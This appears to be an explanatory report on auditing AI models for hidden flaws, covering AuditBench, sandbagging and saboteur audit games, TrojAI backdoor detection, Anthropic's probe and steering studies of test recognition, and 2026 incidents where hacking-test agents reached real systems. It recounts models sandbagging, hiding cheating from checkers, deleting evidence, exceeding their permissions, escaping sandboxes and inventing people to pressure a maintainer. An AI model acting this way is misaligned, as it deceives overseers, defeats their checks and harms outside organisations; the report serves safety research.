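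Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but sometimes helped a lot. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards regulation. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised the figure to 14. Two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

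Good black-box questioning beat the white-box tools here, but two details weaken that conclusion. First, text continuation did best on models trained on documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6%. These models had learned their behaviour by predicting documents, so having them continue a document probably made them reproduce some of the training content, which is close to searching the training data through the model. Second, on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the heavier training, success averaged only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

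Second, the scores measure each tool as used by one auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. One audited model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but Haiku 4.5 kept asking general questions about puzzles after seeing them. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable and might make better use of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect how a tool is packaged to matter less as auditors improve.

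### Audits that include clean models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor raises a false alarm. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included clean models in a game run at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. It also gave models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

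After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' activations, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

The activation readings came from probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's activations. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but double negatives also triggered the probes, so the auditors did not know when to trust them.

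In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. However, it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove sandbagging before a test, since it doesn't matter much there if a benign model also improves.

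A later audit went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on models before release. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

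The automated auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but the averages obscured it, partly because the benign models also behaved erratically. The human found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Five models are too few to estimate error rates reliably. If an audit catches three flawed models out of three, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. If it also clears two benign models out of two, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. The sabotaging models also weren't trained to hide what they were doing, whereas the sandbagging team set out to defeat the auditors, which is probably the main reason the two results differ.

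### TrojAI: detectors for planted triggers

A much larger programme, TrojAI, tested automatic detectors for trojans, another name for backdoors. The US intelligence research agency IARPA launched it in 2019 to find trojans in AI models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the organisers trained many models with and without trojans, released one set to the competing teams and kept a second on government servers. Teams could submit detection software about every 12 hours. The organisers also held back a third set, in case a team had tuned its software to the second by trial and error.

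The organisers first scored detectors with a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, but teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities instead of finding trojans. They therefore switched to the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones.

An AUC combines hits and false alarms across every threshold, so it doesn't give either rate at the threshold a buyer would use. Suppose detector A ranks 80% of trojaned models above every clean one but can't distinguish the other 20% from clean models. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Detector B ranks every trojaned model above 80% of clean ones but can't distinguish trojaned models from the remaining 20% of clean ones. Its AUC is also 0.9. If A's threshold allows no false alarms, A misses a fifth of the trojaned models. B can catch them all, but only by flagging a fifth of the clean models.

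Two approaches dominated the programme. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large, complex networks. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the trojan. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computing.

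Neither approach transferred easily from one kind of AI system to another, for example from images to text. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. They also report that no one can yet remove a trojan and be certain the model is clean.

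The programme also tried sparse autoencoders on two question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by a single word. If a feature had captured the trojan, the trigger word should have changed the active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. In several layers it did, but harmless control inputs produced the same kind of difference, so the test did not show that a feature had captured the trojan.

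### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The main objection to all these audits is that a planted flaw may be a poor stand-in for one that arises by itself, and may be easier to find. Researchers usually plant a flaw through a short burst of extra training on one subject. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tested two methods on AuditBench, found that the changes from such training are concentrated in a few directions among the weights. An auditor who has the model from before the training can subtract its weights from the later ones and examine the difference. TrojAI's organisers trained models from scratch where they could, because comparison with a known source model made detection significantly easier. A flaw that developed gradually over the whole of training might not leave such a concentrated change.

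A planted flaw may also be harder to find than a natural one. Taylor's team trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to do badly in a test might leave its reasoning where an auditor could read it, but it might also adapt to the auditor's methods. According to the TrojAI report, natural trojans, which a model picks up from accidental patterns in its training data, are generally harder to detect than planted ones.

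*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same kind of test to measure how much interpretability tools help, but says it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to natural behaviours. In AuditBench, a tool's value depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw, which is some reason to doubt that the benefit carries over.

Defenders of planted flaws reply that researchers can count what an auditor missed only if they already know the flaws. If an auditor examines an ordinary model and reports three faults, other researchers can check whether the three are real, but not whether there was a fourth. The numbers-go-up essay accepts this but warns of a "huge risk" that researchers will develop methods that work only on planted flaws. It suggests also testing auditors on released models whose faults are now public, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering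 its users. This would be useful, though the list of known faults might be incomplete, and an AI auditor trained after those faults became public may have read about them.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors search a model for hidden goals and find none, "that will provide some assurance". How much depends on the hit rate. Let p be the probability of a flaw before the search, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

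p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and an auditor never raises a false alarm. With a hit rate of 90%, the auditor misses 10 flawed models and clears them along with the 900 clean ones. The chance that a cleared model is flawed falls from 10% to 10/910, or about 1%. With AuditBench's best overall hit rate of 58%, the chance is 42/942, or 4.5%. With the 22% that auditors averaged on the hardest group, it is 78/978, or 8%, which is only slightly below the original 10%.

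False alarms matter too. If an auditor flags half of the flawed models and half of the clean ones, a cleared model has the same 10% chance of being flawed as it did before the audit. The auditors did worse than that in phase one of the sandbagging game, where the only model they cleared was a sandbagger.

Someone who audits a new model doesn't know which of these hit rates applies. The model might resemble AuditBench's document-trained models, on which the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time, or the hardest group, or neither. AuditBench's rates also overstate how well such an audit would do, because the auditor had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. With a clean model, the auditor would have made ten wrong guesses, and someone would have had to check them all.

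Repeating a search helps less when the tool tends to miss the same flaws each time. If each search had an independent 58% chance of finding a flaw, two searches would miss about 18 of the 100 flawed models. But if the tool found half of the flaws 90% of the time and the other half 26% of the time, which also averages 58%, two searches would miss about 28, nearly all from the second half. A different tool that worked on those flaws would help more than searching a third time with the same one.

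## Claude before release: behaviour tests and readings of the model's internals

For each release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document that describes how it tested the model and what it found. The cards from September 2025 to November 2026 combine an automated audit of Claude's behaviour with readings of its activations, partly to find out whether Claude recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic produced most of the results itself.

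This section mainly covers Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone.

### The automated behavioural audit

The audit looks for misaligned behaviour, which means behaviour that the developer does not want, such as deceiving a user or helping with a crime. It works like this:

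1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a few sentences describing a situation that might bring out bad behaviour.
2. An investigator, which is another language model, acts out the situation. It writes the operator's instructions, plays the user and makes up the output of any tools that the tested model calls.
3. A filter model rejects messages that look needlessly unrealistic.
4. The investigator keeps going, often for dozens of messages, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.
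5. A judge model scores the transcript on a list of criteria, and software averages the scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 describes an audit scenario that puts the model in charge of mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with no human user and the goal of maximising production. Sensor data and emails in French show that toxic runoff sometimes reaches the water of three villages and that this saves the company $2.3 million a year. The audit records what the model does when it finds out.

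The audit has grown from about 400 seed instructions for Sonnet 4.5 to about 770 for Opus 4.6 and 1,150 for Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was less than half that of Sonnet 4, the previous best. Opus 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls it the best-aligned model the company had released by nearly every measure.

An average score can hide rare but serious behaviour. Suppose one model gets the worst score, 10, in 2 of 20 conversations and 0 in the rest, while another gets 1 in all 20. Both average 1, although only the first did anything serious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 acknowledges this and adds charts that separate severity from frequency. Anthropic had learned from its blind audit of saboteur models that a person has to read the worst transcripts.

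The investigator and judge are usually Claude models too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran every scenario twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview itself in both roles. A judge from the same family may favour behaviour like its own, or miss a fault that it shares. Anthropic checks some scores by hand. It also runs Petri, a smaller public version of the audit that works with other companies' models. When Petri was used on Opus 4.6, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored the same 362 investigations, and Opus 4.6 still ranked at or near the top. Simple favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain the good results, but judges from different companies can still miss the same faults.

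The audit also covers some settings poorly. When Anthropic gave the investigator a simulated desktop with ordinary office software, Opus 4.6 put instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. It complied with such requests much less often or not at all in text conversations. Opus 4.5 did similarly badly on the desktop.

A more serious gap in testing appeared with Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran alignment tests for 24 hours before letting staff use the model as a coding agent, which it had not done for earlier models. The model passed, but staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. For example, when asked to stop one evaluation job, the model stopped similar jobs for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic writes that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, because long sessions on networked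 computers are hard to imitate in its audit.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch in any audit. Anthropic's monitoring of early versions found clear cases of the model covering up something it had done in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If audit conversations were like ordinary use, 2,300 of them would have at most about a 0.2% chance of including such a case. Seed instructions that tempt the model make these cases more likely to appear, but they also make the situation look more like a test.

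### How a probe and steering work

In about 13% of transcripts from the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the model refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. It told one simulated user that real people do not change their minds so abruptly. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic looks for this in the model's activations.

The simplest tool is a probe. The researcher collects activations for prompts that mention a test and for matching prompts that do not, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

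v = (average with a test) − (average without)

Suppose each activation in a layer has only two numbers, which average (4, 1) for the test prompts and (1, 1) for the others. Then v = (3, 0). To score a new activation, the probe multiplies it by v, number by number, and adds the results. The two averages score 12 and 3, so a reasonable threshold is the midpoint, 7.5. An activation of (3, 2) scores 9, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as representing a test.

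A high score shows only that the activations resemble those for the test prompts. To find out whether the pattern affects behaviour, the researcher steers the model by subtracting some multiple of v while it runs:

a′ = a − c × v

With c = 0.5, the activation (3, 2) becomes (1.5, 2), and its score falls to 4.5, below the threshold. If the model now behaves worse, the pattern probably contributed to its honesty.

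The same subtraction applies to every token (a word or part of a word), including tokens where the pattern was absent. An activation of (1, 5) becomes (−0.5, 5), which the network may never have produced in training. Too much steering therefore makes the model write nonsense. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic set the strength to a tenth of the typical size of the activations, roughly the highest strength that didn't garble either model's output. It also steered with irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", to see what steering does by itself.

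Anthropic also steered Sonnet 4.5 with features from a sparse autoencoder. It had compared an early version of the model with the final one on tests of misalignment. A feature for fake or suspicious content was among those whose activity had increased most, and features for fictional content and machine-generated text had also become more active. So Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test became stronger during training, while its test results improved.

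Another technique, which needs no features, exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The researcher replaces the new model's logits with

new + α × (new − old)

If the word "test" has a logit of 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, α = 1 raises it to 3. Each extra point multiplies the word's odds by about 2.7. Exaggerating the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 this way made the model mention a test more often and earlier in its answer. In one scenario, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test, but the exaggerated version did. This suggests that the ordinary model had some recognition of the test, but too little for it to show in the answer.

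### Behaviour with the signs of a test suppressed

The effect of suppressing these patterns varied a great deal between tests:

| Model | Test | Misaligned behaviour before | Misaligned behaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 tempting scenarios | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Financial crimes | 0% | 0% |
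| Opus 4.6 | Sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime | Near zero | Near zero |
| Opus 4.6 | Automated audit | About the same as Opus 4.5 | Moderately higher, but below Sonnet 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | Automated audit | Below Opus 4.6 | Moderately higher, but still below Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, including one where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. With its internals unaltered, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed 14 patterns in the model's internal activity, one at a time. Suppressing most of them led to misbehaviour in at most 5% of scenarios, and the worst cases reached 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features just as strongly led to no misbehaviour, so random disturbance does not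 explain the result.

Anthropic finds the comparison with Sonnet 4 somewhat reassuring, because that model misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have improved for reasons other than recognising tests. But the tempting scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so Sonnet 4.5's good record on them may not carry over to other kinds of temptation. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 also reacted more strongly to the steering, and in some cases behaved worse than Sonnet 4.

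For the two later models, steering mainly made the audit's misuse attempts more successful. Opus 4.6 cooperated more with harmful requests from users and operators, while the effects on deceiving users and on self-preservation were smaller. Steering had no significant effect on Opus 4.6's answers to biology questions, so Anthropic found no sign that the model was hiding biology knowledge. In the Mythos Preview experiment, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even after steering.

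These results have at least two possible explanations. The models may behave better because they classify the situation as a test, in which case they would help criminals more often in real use. Or, as Anthropic suggests for Opus 4.6, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests. The same check would then protect against misuse in real use, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is.

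Steering may also damage more than the model's recognition of tests. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the incriminating files when unsteered, but when steered it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files without any discussion, which is unusual even for a model that misbehaves. Anthropic thinks the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. A pattern could also combine recognition of a test with something like ethical caution, so that subtracting it removes both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because its prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, but it cannot rule it out.

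In another experiment, without steering, Anthropic ran the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and looked only at runs in which the model did not mention a test. The model tended to behave better when its features for fakery were more active, but these features explained only a small part of the variation in its behaviour between runs.

Steering also doesn't fully suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an activation oracle, the kind of tool that AuditBench tried, on 50 random tokens from each answer in the blackmail test. Steering nearly eliminated written remarks about being tested, but the oracle still often detected that the model recognised the test without saying so. Opus 4.6's clean record on blackmail under steering therefore doesn't show how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

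The oracle's figures may be too high, because Anthropic counted an answer as aware if the oracle mentioned a test for even one of the 50 tokens. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, and these mistakes were independent, Anthropic would wrongly count 64% of answers as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only a concept the researcher chose in advance. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, which is related to the activation oracle and describes the activations at one token.

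A natural language autoencoder adds a check to this idea. One model turns the activations into text, and a second model has to rebuild the activations from that text alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards an accurate copy. If the activations are (3, 4) and the second model rebuilds them as (2.4, 3.2), the squared error is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, against a squared size of 25 for the original, so the text has preserved most of the information. The text may still mislead a reader. For example, the two models could come to use the word "exam" for any formal document. The copy would be accurate, but a person would take the text to mean that the model being studied suspected a test.

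In one audit scenario, a user of a fictional black-market shopping assistant tried to buy highly enriched uranium. Mythos Preview refused and wrote about nuclear proliferation, but did not mention a test. The verbaliser described the model's activations just before the answer as a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

Anthropic used the same tools to study misconduct by early versions. In one case, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer, then used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests that the search was too broad by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became active.

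The readings of the model's internals were useful here because they distinguished the accident from the concealment that followed. The concealment was already visible in the model's written reasoning, where the stated aim was a range that was "tight but not implausibly tight".

In another case, the readings were the only evidence of a motive. Anthropic asked the model to do a task without macros (small programs inside documents). It used macros anyway and added a line to its code setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The verbaliser described this as a trick to fool an automatic checker, although the model had written nothing about checkers. The line looks dishonest even without this reading, but Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a checker had caused the model to write it.

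The tools sometimes give conflicting results. When the model deleted a test file that it had instructions not to modify, the verbaliser's output mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for grading. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser's output and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn a grading feature. That may be right, but a verbaliser is a language model and can produce plausible but false text. Anthropic also found that its probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and only weakly related to the verbaliser's judgements.

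It can also be unclear whose thoughts the text describes. Anthropic warns that its emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a conversation, including the user or someone in a story. Similarly, a feature for hidden malware might be active because the model intends to hide something, or because the code it is processing hides things. To show intent, a researcher would need to suppress the feature and see whether the model still concealed what it did.

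### How often Claude recognises a test

The published rates of evaluation awareness seem to rise steadily, from 13% for Sonnet 4.5 to about 29% for Mythos Preview and 43% for Mythos 5.2. But each figure measures something different:

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Written objections that something was a test or trick | Audit transcript | 13% |
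| Mythos Preview | Any sign of a test, written or internal | Single turn | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Unspoken signs of a test | Separate conversation | 29% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of a test that shaped a choice | Audit transcript | 43% |

The two figures for Mythos Preview depend heavily on the unit being counted. If 7.6% of turns show awareness and the turns are independent, 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn (1 − 0.924⁴). A full investigation usually contains several conversations, and Anthropic found unspoken awareness in most investigations. That count is inflated because some investigations ended with a "debrief" in which the investigator talked openly about evaluation.

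These figures don't show whether Mythos 5.2 recognises tests more often than Mythos Preview did. On whole transcripts, the rate was over 50% for Mythos Preview and 43% for Mythos 5.2, but the Mythos 5.2 figure counts only awareness that influenced what the model did. Anthropic had not applied its Mythos Preview method to any earlier model, so that method can't show a trend before April 2026 either.

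The November figures allow a better comparison. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. According to cheema, 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic used the same scenarios and judge throughout, the rise on this measure is real.

The evidence for the rise in spoken awareness comes partly from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on its own scenarios, and the model made remarks about an evaluation 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic later reported significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. But Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 in the audit, even though Anthropic concluded that it could often tell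 a test from real use without saying so.

For comparison, Anthropic used the verbaliser on 465 real coding sessions by its own staff. It found signs of a test in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, which suggests that the tool does not report signs of a test indiscriminately. But ordinary coding is very different from an audit scenario about shutting a model down, and Anthropic accepts that false readings could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

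Evaluation awareness distorts an audit more when it is concentrated in the scenarios where the model would otherwise misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations that it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 43% of the audit's conversations, the audit will measure a rate of 1.14%. If it recognises 95% of the conversations in which it would otherwise misbehave, the audit will measure 0.1%. Mythos Preview's awareness was concentrated in scenarios about shutdown, dangerous information and agents with a lot of autonomy. It did not obviously behave better in these than in other scenarios, which is mildly reassuring.

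cheema's main criticism of Mythos 5.2's system card is that it gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. The criticism is fair, because a score of 6 or more means by definition that awareness shaped a choice. That choice might have been to refuse a crime or to go along with one because it seemed fictional, and the 43% figure does not separate the two. Anthropic had reported steering results for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, though it described those for the last two mostly in words.

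A tester can also measure part of the effect without steering, by changing what the model is told. In a November 2026 test, telling Fable 5.2 that it was being measured cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. This method does not change the activations, so it avoids the side effects of steering. However, a model may treat the message as a request not to cheat, and being told about a measurement is different from suspecting one. The result still shows that how honest a model appears can depend heavily on information that real users would not normally provide.

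A third approach is to make the scenarios more realistic. For Sonnet 4.5, the filter that rejected implausible messages reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the investigator real internal documents and transcripts to imitate. Making scenarios more realistic is probably the most useful remedy, because it improves the test instead of correcting the score afterwards.

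### The argument for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this evidence in a structured argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. The main concern is that a model might have a severe flaw that nobody has found. The report treats "pervasive" flaws, which affect behaviour generally, separately from those that appear only in certain contexts.

It gives four reasons for thinking that an unknown pervasive flaw is very unlikely:

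- Experience with earlier Claude models makes one unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to produce misalignment make one somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received was somewhat unlikely to produce one.
- The alignment assessment makes one unlikely.

The audits and readings of internals belong to the last of these four reasons. As with blind audits, their weight depends on the hit rate. Suppose the other three reasons leave a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, and an assessment that never raises false alarms finds nothing. With a hit rate of 37%, the lowest consistent with Anthropic's audit of saboteur models, the chance falls only to about 3.2%. The hit rate may be even lower for a model that, unlike those saboteurs, recognises the audit and hides its flaw.

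The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. However, it does not rely on the assessment alone. It also argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to cause serious harm without anyone noticing, and that monitoring, sandboxes and human review would probably limit the harm from a flaw the tests had missed. These arguments matter most for a model that behaves well only in tests, because monitoring covers its real work. They weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic had already concluded in April that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater alignment risk than any earlier release, despite being the best aligned, because it could do more damage when it went wrong.

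Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests outside the audit. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later. Little in the behavioural scores had pointed to this change, since Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview but better than nearly all of Anthropic's other models.

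The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has reviewed many of these cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low, but objects that decisions about Anthropic's risk thresholds are based on "vibes". Staff gather a lot of data and then judge whether the new model has crossed a threshold, without having set a number in advance. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions have been good, but disagrees with the latest decision on automated AI research.

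### OpenAI's shelved model and outside assessors

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in those tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

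Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but because of its hacking ability. A capability test was enough for that decision, whatever the model's intentions, whereas OpenAI had to rely on a measure of how its model tends to behave. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure is in one way easier to interpret than a pass, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use. Evaluation awareness therefore seldom causes a false alarm, unless the model treated the situation as a game.

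Outsiders have had little chance to check most of this. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave late versions to the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research "on fairly short notice". The institute received its version on 22 September, the same month the model was released, and called its work preliminary.

The nonprofit METR had more time with Mythos 5.1, but it studied the model's ability to do AI research, not its alignment. It had ten business days of access through the API and could see the model's written reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. None of this would let an outsider repeat the steering experiments or read the model's activations. The agreement was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

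The terms were similar for Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) made its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, the day of the release. It refers readers to a newer assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

Both companies have since given assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

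OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Employee-like access should let METR see incidents in internal use, which is where Mythos Preview's worst behaviour was discovered. To test claims about a model's internals as well, an assessor needs access to its activations and people who know how to read them.

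## Cyber tests that reached real systems in 2026

The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened during capture-the-flag tests, which measure hacking ability. In these tests, an agent (a language model that can run software and work for hours on its own) has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. In 2026, some agents also broke into real companies' systems, and one tried to deceive a real programmer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed such cases within two weeks.

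### Three disclosures

OpenAI was the first to report such an incident, on 21 July. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and offline. Starting in May, they left one another messages in a shared software-download service and exploited flaws in it to get online. In July, agents stuck on a very hard hacking test called ExploitGym looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

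An OpenAI team had seen some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the messages or what they meant. They had the service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents were online again.

Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. Six of them, in three separate incidents, had reached real organisations:

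- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
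- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

The search had also skipped some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, a January case involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to a follow-up it published in September.

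AISI's case began with a security alert on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

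| Tester | Internet access | How agents reached real systems | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked | Exploited unknown software flaws | An alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Used the open connection | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Used the open connection | An alert about unusual network traffic |

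Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, warns that treating the three as one kind of failure will lead to the wrong remedy. Stronger barriers would have helped OpenAI, for example, but AISI had chosen to put no barrier between its agents and the internet.

It is hard to estimate how often this happens. At AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in a total of 44 runs, but by the 3/n rule their average rate could still be as high as about 7%. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Anthropic's rate looks far lower, at 6 runs in 141,006, but that total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, whereas AISI's agents all had open access.

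### Realism against containment

AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. If an agent fails only because it cannot download a standard tool, the tester learns little about what the agent could do for a criminal. For the same reason, all three organisations ran the models without the filters that block hacking in the public versions.

These choices affect how often agents misbehave. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rates from these tests are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

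They also weaken the tester's control over the agent's contact with the outside world, which is what makes the environment controlled. AISI did not tell its agents to leave outsiders alone because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. It relied on the models' own restraint, which nobody had tested under these conditions. AISI had a warning on 21 July, a week before the alert, when it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

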